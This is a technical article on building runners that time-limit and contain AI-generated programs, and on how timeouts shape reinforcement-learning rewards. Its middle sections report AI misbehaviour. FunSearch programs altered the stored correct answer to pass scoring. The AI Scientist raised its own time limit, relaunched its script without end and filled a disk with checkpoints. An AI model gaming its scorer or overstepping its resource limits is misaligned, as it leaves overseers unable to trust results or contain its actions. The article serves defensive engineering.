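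A single wall-clock limit of 10 seconds would have failed the correct program in the last row. It is therefore sensible to judge a program's speed by CPU time and to set a longer wall-clock limit to stop programs that wait. The same problem arises in programming contests, where automated judges run entrants' programs against hidden tests. The contest site Codeforces has a separate verdict, "idleness limit exceeded", for programs that wait without using the processor. The competition that uses BenchExec allows each tool 15 minutes of CPU time and 15 GB of memory per task.

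Other programs can affect how much CPU time a program uses, because cores share parts of the hardware. Beyer and colleagues measured this by running two instances of a verification tool at once on a set of 2,414 programs. The work took 16 hours of CPU time when each instance had its own physical core, and 25 hours when both shared one physical core, which the operating system presents as two virtual cores. The increase was 53%, calculated from the unrounded times. At that average rate, a program that normally needs 7 seconds would need 10.7 and exceed a ten-second limit. They warn that the size of the effect depends on the tool and the machine.

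Measurements of CPU time can also miss part of a process tree. Traditionally, the kernel adds a child's CPU time to its parent's total only after the child has ended and the parent has waited for it. In the 2013 competition, this made the figures far too low for one tool that ran several methods in separate processes. The organisers discovered the error by chance, had the tool changed and repeated the runs. A control group counts the CPU time of every process in it, whether or not the parent waits.

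To measure wall-clock time, the runner needs a clock that only moves forward and does so at a constant rate. Most operating systems provide one. The ordinary system clock can jump when the computer corrects it. If it jumped an hour ahead, a timer based on it would end every running candidate at once.

### Timeouts inside the language

Some runners execute the candidate in their own Python process and rely on a Python alarm, as Sasanka and Krommydas did in their evolutionary search. When the alarm signal arrives, Python at first only records that it has arrived. According to the documentation of Python's *signal* module, the handler runs at a later point, for example at the next bytecode instruction. (Bytecode instructions are the simple steps into which Python translates a program.) An endless Python loop executes many of these every second, so the alarm interrupts it promptly. But a single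 instruction can call a long calculation written in C:

```python
min(range(100_000_000_000))
```

In *Occasionally check for Ctrl-C in long-running operations like sum*, a message on Python's bug tracker, Hettinger (2016) gives this search for the smallest of 100 billion numbers as one of many such cases. At 50 million numbers a second, the search takes about 33 minutes, and a one-second alarm would take effect only after it finishes. Hettinger argued against adding signal checks to such operations because they would slow some of the most heavily used loops in Python and ordinary users almost never have the problem. The argument is weaker for a runner that executes thousands of generated programs, but such a runner can solve the problem outside Python.

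Even a handler that runs on time may not end the candidate. It normally raises an exception to leave the candidate's code, and the candidate may catch it:

```python
while True:
    try:
        attempt()
    except Exception:
        pass
```

If the handler raises an ordinary exception while `attempt()` is running, this loop discards it and continues, and a one-time alarm does not go off again. Programmers often write such loops to retry an unreliable operation, so a candidate can defeat the timeout by accident.

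If the candidate program runs in a separate thread, the runner can stop waiting for it after ten seconds, but Python has no general way to end a thread, so the candidate keeps using the processor in the background. SIGKILL avoids these difficulties because it ends a process without running any of that process's code. The candidate therefore has to run in a separate process, with the timer in the runner.

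### Killing the descendants as well

A separate process is not enough if the candidate has started others. The following Python code is a common way to run a program with a ten-second limit:

```python
p = subprocess.Popen(["python3", "candidate.py"],
                     stdout=subprocess.PIPE)
try:
    output, _ = p.communicate(timeout=10)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    p.kill()
    output, _ = p.communicate()
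```

If the candidate program has started a helper that sleeps for an hour, `p.kill()` ends the candidate's own process after ten seconds but leaves the helper running. The helper has inherited the output pipe, the channel through which the runner reads what the candidate prints. A reader reaches the end of a pipe only after every process that can write to it has closed it. The runner therefore waits for the helper and hangs for most of an hour, even though its timeout worked.

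The open pipe can also turn a correct answer into a timeout. If the candidate prints the right number after one second and exits but leaves the helper running, `communicate` keeps waiting for the end of the output and reports a timeout after ten seconds. The correct answer is already in the runner's memory, but a runner that gives every timeout a score of 0 would ignore it.

Listing all descendants and killing them one by one can fail because a fork bomb can start new processes between the listing and the killing. If the group is at its cap of 64, each killed process makes room for another. Beyer and colleagues note that a program can also do this by accident, for instance when it has faulty logic for restarting crashed helpers. If a runner kills only the helpers, the program starts more.

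Unix can also signal all the processes in a process group at once, but a process can leave its group with a single system call, and programs meant to run in the background often do. Killing processes by name is worse, because a command such as `killall python3` would also end the other candidate programs and any runner written in Python.

Control groups let the runner kill every process a program has started, because a process cannot leave its group without permission. If the runner writes 1 to the file `cgroup.kill`, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and its subgroups, including any that are just starting. Beyer and colleagues wrote before this file existed, so they froze the group to stop its processes from running, sent SIGKILL to all of them, and then unfroze the group so that the signals took effect. Their tool, BenchExec, added support for the newer control groups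 in version 3.18.

Linux offers a second method through PID namespaces, which give a set of processes their own numbering. When the first process in a namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others in it.

### Orphans and zombies

An orphan is a process that is still running after its parent has ended. The kernel gives it a new parent, usually `init`, the first process on the system. In the example of the sleeping helper, killing the candidate's first process turns the helper into an orphan. A search for the candidate's children no longer finds the helper because it has a new parent, but it is still in the candidate's control group.

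A zombie is a process that has finished but whose parent has not yet collected its exit status. The parent *reaps* the zombie by collecting this status with the system call `wait`, which lets the system free the zombie's entry in the process table. Until the zombie is reaped, the kernel keeps its process number, exit status and resource usage, according to Void Linux's *wait(2)* manual page. If the table fills up, the system cannot create any more processes.

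A zombie uses no CPU time, and SIGKILL has no effect on it because it has already ended. A few zombies are harmless, but a runner that never reaps them loses one process-table entry per candidate. At 1,024 candidates per batch, a table with 32,768 entries would fill after 32 batches, even if every candidate were correct. If the runner ends, `init` adopts its zombies and reaps them, so restarting the runner hides the mistake for a while.

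The first process in a PID namespace acts as `init` and becomes the parent of orphaned processes. If the candidate is the first process, it probably has no code to reap processes it did not start, so zombies can accumulate until the namespace ends. Running a small dedicated `init` program as the first process prevents this.

A runner can delete a control group before it has reaped every process in it. Zombies remain associated with their group, but the kernel treats a group that contains only zombies as empty.

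### A runner in eight steps

A runner can combine these methods as follows. The numbers are examples, and suitable values depend on the task.

1. Create a new control group and an empty working directory for the candidate. A group that served an earlier candidate may still contain cached file data, which would count towards the next candidate's memory use.

2. Set the limits on memory, swap, CPU rate and process count. The candidate should run under an ordinary account without permission to write to the group's files, since it could otherwise raise its own limits.

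3. Cap the output and the disk space. The runner can keep the first megabyte of output and discard the rest while continuing to read. If it stopped reading, the pipe would fill up, typically after 64 kilobytes, and the candidate would wait at its next `print` until the timeout. A correct program with a long output fails in the same way if the runner reads nothing until the program has exited. For disk space, the runner can use a file system of fixed size or a quota. The control-group setting `io.max` limits only the speed of reading and writing, not the amount of data. It is also useful to set `RLIMIT_CORE` to 0, because a crashing program may otherwise write a copy of its memory to disk.

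4. Start a wall-clock timer of 30 seconds, then start the candidate. The new process must enter the control group before it executes any of the candidate's code, because children that it starts earlier would remain outside. The runner itself stays outside the group so that it survives the kill.

5. Kill the whole tree with `cgroup.kill` when the timer expires or the group exceeds its total CPU time. The runner should do the same after the first process has ended normally, since helpers may still be running. The file `cgroup.events` shows when no live process remains.

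6. Reap the candidate's first process. The new parent of any orphans has to reap those.

7. Delete the candidate's files, including temporary files outside the working directory. This is easier if every run has its own private `/tmp`. Two candidates that both write to `/tmp/result.txt` then cannot overwrite each other's data, and a later candidate cannot read an answer that an earlier one left behind.

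8. Record which limit ended the run, and then remove the control group. The order matters because the kernel's counters are files in the group's directory and disappear with it.

BenchExec carries out most of these steps. In their 2017 paper, Beyer and colleagues saw no need to restrict what a tool writes to disk, because they assumed the tools would mainly calculate and write little. *Reliable Benchmarking*, a 2026 talk by Wendler, Beyer and Löwe, still describes storage access and networking as irrelevant for many solvers and verifiers. A coding agent that installs packages and starts servers uses both heavily, so its runner has to limit disk space as well.

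The exit code alone does not identify which limit ended a process, because a timeout and a memory kill both use SIGKILL, which a shell reports as 137. The runner has to note whether its own timer expired, compare the CPU time in `cpu.stat` with the limit, and read the `oom_kill` counter in `memory.events`. It should also record the counter in `pids.events`, but a value above zero does not prove that the process cap caused a failure. A program capped at 64 processes may fail to start another, continue running and still print the right answer.

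Contest judges normally report "time limit exceeded", "memory limit exceeded" and "wrong answer" as separate verdicts. A training system can likewise record a *resource-limit failure* separately from a wrong answer when a run fails because it exceeds a time or memory limit, whether or not its answer would have been right. If the runner returns only "failed", later stages cannot recover the cause from the score.

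## Language models as authors of the programs, 2021 to 2024

By 2021, language models could write a complete Python function from a short description. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained for this, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 exercises they had written by hand. Each exercise has a description of the function and an average of 7.7 tests. Because many different programs can solve the same exercise, they checked the programs by running them rather than by comparing their text with a sample solution. They generated 200 programs per exercise, or 32,800 in all. Codex solved 28.8% of the exercises with a single program, and 70.2% when only one of 100 programs had to pass.

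### The HumanEval harness

OpenAI released the exercises with a small runner, usually called the HumanEval harness. It starts a separate process for each candidate. Inside that process, it creates a temporary working directory, disables a number of Python functions, sets an alarm (by default for three seconds) and executes the candidate together with its tests. The parent process waits one second longer than the alarm:

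```python
p.start()
p.join(timeout=timeout + 1)
if p.is_alive():
    p.kill()
if not result:
    result.append("timed out")
```

The second timer covers cases where a Python alarm fails. For example, the search for the smallest of 100 billion numbers ends after four seconds because the parent process kills it.

The last two lines of the code record a timeout whenever the process leaves no result. If a candidate fills the machine's memory and the kernel kills it after half a second, it also leaves no result, so the harness reports this as "timed out". A killed process also cannot delete its temporary directory, so any files in it remain on the disk.

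The disabled functions include `os.fork`, `os.system`, `os.kill` and `subprocess.Popen`, as well as several that delete or rename files. The harness replaces each with `None`, so a candidate that calls `os.fork()` fails immediately with an error. This stops a fork bomb that uses `os.fork()`, but not one that uses `posix.fork()`, because Python offers the same function under both names and the harness removes only one. A kernel limit on the number of processes would stop both kinds of fork bomb.

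The function that disables all this can also set a memory limit, but the harness calls it without one. A candidate that fills memory at 5 GB a second could therefore use up to 20 GB before the parent process kills it, and by default the harness runs four candidates at once.

OpenAI's developers knew that these measures were weak and warned in a comment that the disabling function "is NOT a security sandbox". They also deactivated the line that executes the candidate program, so the released harness runs no candidates until the user restores it. In a warning above that line, they explain that a model is very unlikely to write overtly malicious code but may write destructive code because it lacks ability or alignment. Later evaluation software contains copies of the disabling function and its warning.

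In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues ran the programs in containers under gVisor, which emulates the host's resources to limit direct access to the host. Firewall rules blocked all network connections the experiment did not need. Their stated aims were to stop programs from changing a host or network, persisting there, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. They did not list preventing resource exhaustion, perhaps because such short functions seldom exhaust a machine's resources in three seconds.

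A timeout counts as a failure, and one wrong timeout can noticeably change the results for difficult exercises. Suppose two of the 200 programs for an exercise are correct. A random selection of 100 programs has a 75% chance of including at least one of them. If a busy machine makes one of the two run longer than three seconds, the chance falls to 50%.

### Correct but too slow

DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each programming contest problem, discarded about 99% of them because they failed the examples in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of the rest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes one problem with strings of up to 100,000 letters, where a program may use at most two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. Such limits in programming contests exclude simple methods that would eventually give the right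 answer.

A time limit has this effect only if some test is large enough to make the slow program exceed it. Li and colleagues collected many of their problems and tests from Codeforces, but the site does not show tests longer than about 400 characters in full. A program that compares every pair of letters in a string, at ten million comparisons a second, needs 8 milliseconds for 400 letters and more than eight minutes for 100,000, so it would pass if only the short tests were available.

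Li and colleagues call such programs "slow positives" to distinguish them from false positives, which pass the tests but are wrong. To catch more bad programs, they generated up to 200 additional tests per problem by slightly changing existing inputs, such as raising a number by one or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. They also removed problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems where all the tests had the same answer.

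They then checked the effect by hand. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that a smaller AlphaCode model had apparently solved, and examined one accepted program for each. They did the same for APPS, an older collection of programming problems. In the following table, the middle column is the difference between two published figures:

| Dataset | Wrong | Correct but too slow | Wrong or too slow |
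|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| AlphaCode's dataset before the changes | 62% | 26% | 88% |
| AlphaCode's dataset after the changes | 4% | 42% | 46% |

The new tests removed almost all the wrong programs but left many slow ones. This is expected when tests are made by slightly changing short inputs, since a 400-letter string with two letters swapped still has 400 letters. The share of slow programs rose partly because fewer of the accepted programs were wrong. Of the correct programs, 13 out of 19 were too slow before the changes and 21 out of 48 afterwards, so the new tests may also have rejected some slow programs, although the samples are too small to be sure.

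AlphaCode solved at best 34.2% of the problems held out from training in this dataset, with at most ten submissions per problem. That figure probably includes programs that the real contest would have rejected as too slow. Subtracting 46% would not correct it, because the manual check covered only 50 problems that a smaller model had apparently solved. Li and colleagues also submitted AlphaCode's programs to Codeforces itself, which applied its full tests and limits. AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants in ten contests. The gaps in the dataset's tests did not affect that result, but they matter more when the tests are used to reward a model during training.

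### FunSearch discards what exceeds its limits

FunSearch, another DeepMind system and a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, returned to evolutionary search. Its language model writes new programs based on earlier ones (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluator that runs every new program under time and memory limits and discards any that exceed either limit or return an invalid output.

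A discarded program gets no score, so later programs cannot build on it. Becker and Gottschlich's evolutionary system, by contrast, gave credit for output produced before the cut-off. FunSearch did not update its language model during the search, and its prompts contained only surviving programs. The model therefore had no record of attempts that had been too slow, and could write much the same program again.

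Discarding programs that exceed a time limit can also remove good ideas that are slow to run. In one of FunSearch's main problems, the search looked for the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each candidate program was a function that gave every point a priority. An eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction has 3^8 = 6,561 points. A function that takes one millisecond per point finishes the grid in about 7 seconds, and one that takes ten milliseconds per point needs about 66 seconds. Under a 30-second limit, the search would discard the slower function even if its priorities led to a larger set.

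Time and memory limits do not protect the scoring procedure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour, including one from Alexander Novikov, who worked on FunSearch. He said that some programs changed their input arguments or global variables, and that FunSearch found where the correct answer was stored in memory and altered it to make the task easier. This suggests that the candidate program and the scoring code shared a process, as they do in the HumanEval harness. Comparing the output in a separate process prevents a program from altering the stored answer in this way.

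AlphaEvolve is now available as a commercial service with a time limit on each search. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a search stops after 24 hours by default and seven days at most. The default settings allow 100 programs, one at a time. Each program still needs its own timeout, because a single endless loop could otherwise occupy the search until it reached its time limit.

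### Three incidents with The AI Scientist

In August 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at two universities presented The AI Scientist, a system that carries out small machine-learning projects and writes papers about them. Its language model receives a working experiment script and an idea, edits the script, and receives the results after each run. These experiments had a time limit of two hours, compared with three seconds for HumanEval's programs. They also needed to train models and save files, so the program running them could not simply disable most system functions.

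*The AI Scientist* (2024), the system's original paper, reports three incidents in a short passage on safe code execution and attributes them to "minimal direct sandboxing" in the implementation.

In one run, the model added a system call that made the experiment script start itself again, and the number of Python processes grew until a person intervened. According to the model's note on the edit, the call would start the next experiment when the current one had finished. If so, each script would have run its experiment, started one successor and waited for it, adding one or two processes per experiment rather than doubling the number as some fork bombs do.

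A process cap would have contained this growth. A two-hour time limit would also have worked if the runner killed the whole process tree. The runner in the released code uses Python's `subprocess.run`, which on timeout kills only the process it started, so the successors could have continued. The HumanEval harness would have blocked the call because it disables `os.system`.

In another run, the model changed the script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model being trained, after every training step. The files took up nearly a terabyte. Checkpoints allow training to resume after a crash, but keeping one for every step is rarely useful. A disk quota would have stopped this. With a quota of 20 gigabytes and checkpoints of ten megabytes each, the script would have failed with a disk-full error after 2,000 steps. A limit on the size of individual files would not have helped.

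In the third kind of incident, which occurred several times, an experiment exceeded its time limit and the model edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In the example that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, it raised the limit from two hours to four. An ordinary wall-clock timer in the runner would still have ended the experiment after two hours, regardless of the limit in the script, as long as the timer was in a file the model could not edit.

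The extra time would have been large by the project's standards. A run of about fifty ideas took 12 hours on eight graphics processors, or just under two processor-hours per idea. A single four-hour experiment on one processor would have used about twice that.

### Did the time-limit edit break a rule?

The researchers presented the edit as the system bypassing a constraint. *The AI Scientist* calls it creative but notes possible implications for AI safety. Sakana AI wrote in its announcement that the system sometimes tried to increase its chance of success by "modifying and launching its own execution script". Two years later, Dharna and colleagues, including two of the system's developers, described "sneaky ways" to run code for longer. They considered these attempts easy to spot and correct, but asked what a more devious system might do.

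A reader who had examined the released code rejected this account in an online discussion. The prompt did not mention the time limit, forbid changes to it, or distinguish the runner from the experiment code. The model had edited `experiment.py`, the file it was supposed to edit. The limit in the published screenshot seemed to belong to an earlier version of that file, while the released system keeps the limit in a separate file that the model cannot change. On this reading, the model altered part of its own experiment, and there was no sandbox to escape.

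The same reader attributed the endless relaunching to a misunderstanding. According to the prompt, "we" would run a certain command after each change, and an instruction in capital letters required the proposed change to use this command format. The model may have taken this to mean that it had to put the command into the script. Another participant compared the time-limit edit to a junior engineer getting a failing test to pass by raising its timeout. This comparison fits the model's note, which stated that the run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and suggested increasing the limit or finding some way to handle timeouts.

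The objection is largely convincing about intent. A model told only that its script ran out of time has little reason to treat the time limit in that script as a rule. However, the evidence is incomplete because the version in the screenshot does not match the released code. A comment next to the old limit could have instructed the model not to change it.

Dharna and colleagues also write that the system ran in a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper. Sakana AI's announcement recommends sandboxing as a remedy, which suggests that the system lacked it at the time. The earlier documents probably describe the original set-up more accurately. The 2024 paper reports that manual intervention ended the relaunching, whereas Dharna and colleagues write that the script crashed.

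The model's reason for the edit makes little difference to how a runner should be designed. A limit in a file the model can rewrite works only while the model leaves it unchanged, and the model can remove it by mistake as easily as in a deliberate attempt to evade it. Clearer instructions might have prevented the edit, but only a timer outside the script would also have stopped an accidental endless loop.

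### Later research agents

*The AI Scientist* recommends running the system in a container, limiting its storage and blocking internet access except to a search engine for scientific papers. It also mentions an advantage of the loose restrictions. The researchers had forgotten to create the results folder in one template, and the system corrected the error in every successful run. Tighter rules about which files the model may change could have prevented such repairs, although limits on time, processes and disk space would not have.

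The second version of the system, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), no longer needs a human-written experiment script. It explores a tree of alternative programs and continues from those that work best, so a program that times out need not delay the others. The instructions published with the code warn that the system may start unintended processes and tell users to run it in a sandbox such as a Docker container. Docker does not limit a container's memory or number of processes by default, so users still have to set these limits.

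In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), another research agent, which designs and analyses psychological experiments, chooses the timeout for its own code up to a fixed ceiling, much like the soft and hard values of a Unix resource limit. The agent can give a long statistical analysis more time without editing the runner, and the system still stops an endless loop at the ceiling. The system also monitors storage and enforces a hard limit on it.

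## When a timeout became a training reward, 2025 and 2026

FunSearch threw away every program that exceeded its limits, but its language model stayed the same throughout the search. Reinforcement learning changes the model after every batch. If the runner scores a timeout as 0, training makes similar programs less likely, whether the program was stuck in an endless loop or was correct and needed one more second. Training reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways to handle timeouts, and some of these methods contradict each other.

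### Eight samples and two timeouts

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several samples for each exercise and compares them only with one another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give the advantage of sample *i* as

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

where *r*ᵢ is the sample's reward, *μ* is the mean reward of the group and *σ* is its standard deviation.

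Suppose the model writes eight programs for an exercise and four are correct. If all four finish in time, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct program gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

Now suppose that two of the correct programs exceed the time limit and score 0. The group has two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The fast correct programs each get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73. The slow correct programs and the four wrong programs each get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58, so training pushes the model away from slow and wrong solutions equally.

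If the system leaves the two timeouts out of the update, six samples remain and two of them are correct. The mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation 0.471, which gives +1.41 for the fast correct programs and −0.71 for the wrong ones. The slow programs have no effect. The following table adds three other treatments:

| Treatment of the two slow correct programs | Fast correct | Slow correct | Wrong |
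|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Leave them out entirely | +1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Count them as 0 in the mean, but do not train on them | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Give them half credit | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Rerun them with more time and give full credit | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the penalty for an isolated timeout. If seven of eight programs pass and the eighth is equally correct but times out, its advantage is −2.65. The variant Dr.GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division, which gives −0.88. On a hard exercise, if the only two correct programs in the group time out, all eight samples score 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from having solved the exercise twice.

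### Scoring a timeout as zero

A reward of zero for a timeout is easiest to defend where speed is part of the task, as in programming contests. It also discourages endless loops and can be assigned without determining why a run was slow.

*Timely Machine* (2026) describes training in which a time limit is an explicit part of the task, for example a text adventure game with a limit of about 48 seconds. Any run that exceeds the limit gets a reward of 0. A successful run within the limit gets a bonus proportional to sin(π*t*/2*T*), where *t* is the time used and *T* the limit. This factor rises from 0.71 at half the limit to 1 at the limit, so a run that finishes just in time gets a higher reward than an equally successful quick one. Because this encourages the model to use all its time, giving zero for a timeout does not always favor speed.

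*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes training agents that work by writing and executing code. On one set of tasks, a run that times out because of an endless loop scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. On a second set, where agents repair faults in software projects, a patch that fails its tests scores 0, but a timeout, a crash or a missing patch scores −0.2. The stated purpose is to distinguish runs that produced nothing to test from runs that produced a wrong patch.

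That small penalty can have a large effect. In a group of 16 runs where 12 end with a wrong patch and four time out, the mean reward is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.087. Under the GRPO formula, each timeout then gets an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong patch gets +0.58. Training makes wrong patches more likely because they score above the mean. If one of the 12 patches is right, each remaining wrong patch gets −0.05 and each timeout gets −0.79.

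The argument against scoring a timeout as 0 is that it may teach the model to avoid correct solutions. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) tested a related error by adding exercises whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution, and the opposite error by using weak tests that accepted wrong programs. Both could make training settle early on a poor policy or collapse altogether. The paper hypothesizes that the first error leads the model to discard correct algorithms. Those false failures came from faulty tests, not time limits, but wrongly scoring a program 0 affects the advantages in the same way in both cases.

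### Leaving timeouts out

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) introduced a software-repair agent trained only with reinforcement learning. According to the model's page, *DeepSWE Preview*, training ignored runs that took more than 20 minutes to generate, reached the maximum number of steps or filled the model's context (the amount of text it can process at once). A reward of zero could be misleading for such a run, because it may have been close to a solution or slowed by an overloaded server.

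A month later, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warned against this practice, citing DeepSWE. In its experiments, runs that filled the context were often stuck in a repetitive loop. Discarding them removed examples that could have taught the model to avoid loops, so looping could become more frequent. These loops were repeated actions by the agent rather than repeated instructions in a program, but discarding the runs has the same effect on training in both cases.

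Suppose four of eight programs are correct, two finish quickly with wrong answers, and two loop forever. If the loops score 0, both kinds of failure get a training signal of −1. If the system leaves the loops out, the wrong programs get −1.41 and the loops get 0. Training then discourages wrong answers but not infinite loops, so when an answer might well be wrong, the model would do better, on average, by producing a program that never ends.

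A run can also be left out in two ways, which produce different advantages. *ScienceIDE* (2026) counts runs that reach a limit towards the group's mean but doesn't train the model on their text. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) does the same for search agents that exceed a limit on text or turns, so that these runs can't destabilise the update directly but still affect the comparison with the others. In the first example, this method gives the fast correct programs an advantage of +1.73, as if the timeouts had been ordinary failures. Part of the preference for speed therefore remains, even though no slow program receives a negative advantage.

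*Explore More, Drift Less* removes runs before computing the mean and standard deviation, but only if the server was at fault, for example when the kernel killed a process because another run on the same machine had used up the memory. If the system scored such a run 0 and ignored it only afterwards, the false failure would still distort the advantages of all the other runs. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a similar correction. During development, training had treated infrastructure failures as failures of the model. The corrected system retries them, marks any that persist with a value outside the normal range of rewards, and excludes those from both the group statistics and the update.

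The special value matters because a plain 0 can't later be told apart from a wrong answer. *Code-A1* retries a failed execution up to five times and then gives the sample a reward of 0, on the grounds that samples in a group with identical rewards have an advantage of zero. That is true if the server fails for the whole group, but if it fails for one sample and the other seven pass, the failed sample gets an advantage of −2.65 under the GRPO formula.

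Excluding only the server's failures keeps the penalty for endless loops, but someone has to decide which failures are the server's. *ClawGym II* (2026) lists execution timeouts among infrastructure failures unrelated to the model. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, by contrast, a timeout caused by the agent's own code counts against the agent. Either can be right for a given run, since a slow disk and an endless loop can both cause a timeout. The number of doubtful cases can be large. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) audited early training runs and attributed at least one failure to the sandbox in about 16% of them.

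*Explore More, Drift Less* calls its rule a heuristic rather than a proof. If a fault caused by the agent is attributed to the server, a failure disappears from the group and the result looks too good. If a server fault is attributed to the agent, the agent loses credit for a run it might have completed. The training system did not log how many runs it excluded. Similar training runs had levelled off at a score of about 47 before the server was improved, and reached 73 to 74 afterwards. The paper could not determine how much of the gain came from fewer false failures and how much from losing fewer runs.

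### Half marks for unfinished work

A run that reaches its limit may already have produced the right answer. *SWE-Master* (2026) examined this for software-repair agents limited to 90 minutes and 150 turns per run. Early in training, about 20% of runs reached a limit on time, turns or text and scored 0. Many agents kept writing and revising tests without submitting their work. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. When the team tested the patches from these runs separately, 24.3% had already solved the problem, or roughly 5% of all runs.

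They solved this by automatically submitting the current code when a run reaches a limit. If the code passes all the tests, the run earns 0.5 instead of 1. An agent stuck in a loop still scores 0 unless it has already repaired the fault. The system also excludes containers that fail to start, and it shows the agent how many turns are left after each one.

*SWE-Master* compares each reward with the average of the other samples in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose one of four runs submits a correct patch, another has a correct patch when time runs out, and two fail. With half credit, the unfinished correct run gets 0.5 − 1/3 = +0.17. If timeouts earned zero, it would get −0.33, the same as the two failures. Half credit therefore reinforces the unfinished run, but less strongly than the submitted one.

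This works because a repair agent leaves files that the runner can test. A contest program that times out before printing its answer leaves no answer to check. But it may have passed some tests before timing out on a larger one, and many systems give credit for the share of tests passed. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in one experiment, with up to five tests and a ten-second limit, and adds a bonus of 2 for passing them all. With five tests, a program that passes four and times out on the fifth scores 0.8, while a complete solution scores 3.

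In their study of pass rates, Li and colleagues compared a binary reward with partial credit for the share of tests passed. They trained three models, using 16 samples per exercise and 768 updates. Partial credit sometimes helped early on but did not reliably improve the final result. For the main 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the average share of test exercises solved by a single program was 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% with the binary reward. The share solved by at least one of 16 programs was 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% with the binary reward.

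One of their examples shows how a slow program can mislead this kind of training. The task is to find, for each cell of a grid, the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. One program multiplied all the cells together, then divided the product by each cell in turn. Python integers can be any length, so this works on small grids. But a grid of 100,000 nine-digit numbers has a product of more than 800,000 digits, which the program must divide 100,000 times. The program passed 84% of the tests before timing out, so it had a higher advantage than another failed program that was closer to a workable method but contained a logical error.

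To see how common this was, Li and colleagues took 392 exercises for which no sampled program passed every test. A language model compared each program with a correct solution and judged whether it was nearly right or followed a different, inefficient or test-specific approach. In 57.4% of the exercises, training would have reinforced a program of the second kind while discouraging one that was nearly right. The figure was as low as 21.5% with other instructions and another judge. Because this method classes inefficient programs as unhelpful by definition, it can't show whether a correct brute-force program might help a model learn to write an efficient one. The training results are better evidence for that, and they show no lasting benefit from partial credit.

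### More time and adaptive limits

Rerunning a slow program with a longer time limit can show whether it is correct, if it finishes. In the original example, all four correct programs would then get +1, and training would not reward speed. But if 5% of a batch of 1,024 candidates exceed a ten-second limit, rerunning those 51 with a limit of 100 seconds takes up to 85 minutes of processor time, and any endless loops among them run for the full 100 seconds. *Code-A1* and *iCoder-27B* use retries for infrastructure failures, where a second attempt is more likely to help.

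A runner can reduce the number of doubtful cases by choosing a suitable limit for each exercise from the start. Li and colleagues timed a reference solution and allowed three times as long, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. Exercises without a reference solution had a limit of 10 seconds. The rule works out as follows:

| Reference solution | Three times as long | Limit used | Limit relative to the reference |
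|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 1.2 s | 10 s | 25 times |
| 5 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 times |
| 12 s | 36 s | 30 s | 2.5 times |

On short exercises, the lower bound lets a program take 25 times as long as the 0.4-second reference and still pass, which allows for a clumsy implementation or a busy machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that two execution systems gave similar results with a ten-second limit but diverged rapidly below one second. The upper bound stops an endless loop after 30 seconds per test, but it leaves little or no extra time for slow exercises, and a reference solution that took 31 seconds would fail its own test.

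An adaptive limit works well only if its reference solution is efficient. If a carelessly written reference takes 9 seconds instead of 1, the limit rises from 10 to 27 seconds.

### Faster programs, more wrong answers

Smaller tests, like a longer limit, can reduce the pressure for speed. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in the size of the tests that counted towards the reward. All versions used a binary reward. In the loosest, a program earned 1 if it passed every test with an input shorter than 100 characters. Others raised this threshold in tenfold steps up to a million characters, and the strictest counted all tests.

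The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model in three settings. In the first, it reasoned and then wrote a program. In the second, it could also run Python while working, and in the third, it had a terminal and a file system. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model in the first setting. They then evaluated every model on the same full tests from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The runner sorted the tests by size and stopped at the first failure. A wrong answer or a crash within the time and memory limits counted as a correctness failure, not a resource-limit failure.

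Looser training tests led to more resource-limit failures, and stricter ones to more correctness failures. For the 32B model without tools, three repeated training runs produced the following averages on hard problems:

| Tests that counted in training | Resource-limit failures | Correctness failures |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% |

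The standard deviations across repeated runs were 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points, much smaller than the differences in the table. Yet the share of hard problems solved was nearly the same late in training, and the share solved across the whole benchmark was 61.7% with the looser tests and 61.6% with all of them. The pattern held in all three settings. For the 7B model, it appeared even on medium-difficulty problems, which suggests that it arises wherever a model approaches the limit of its ability.

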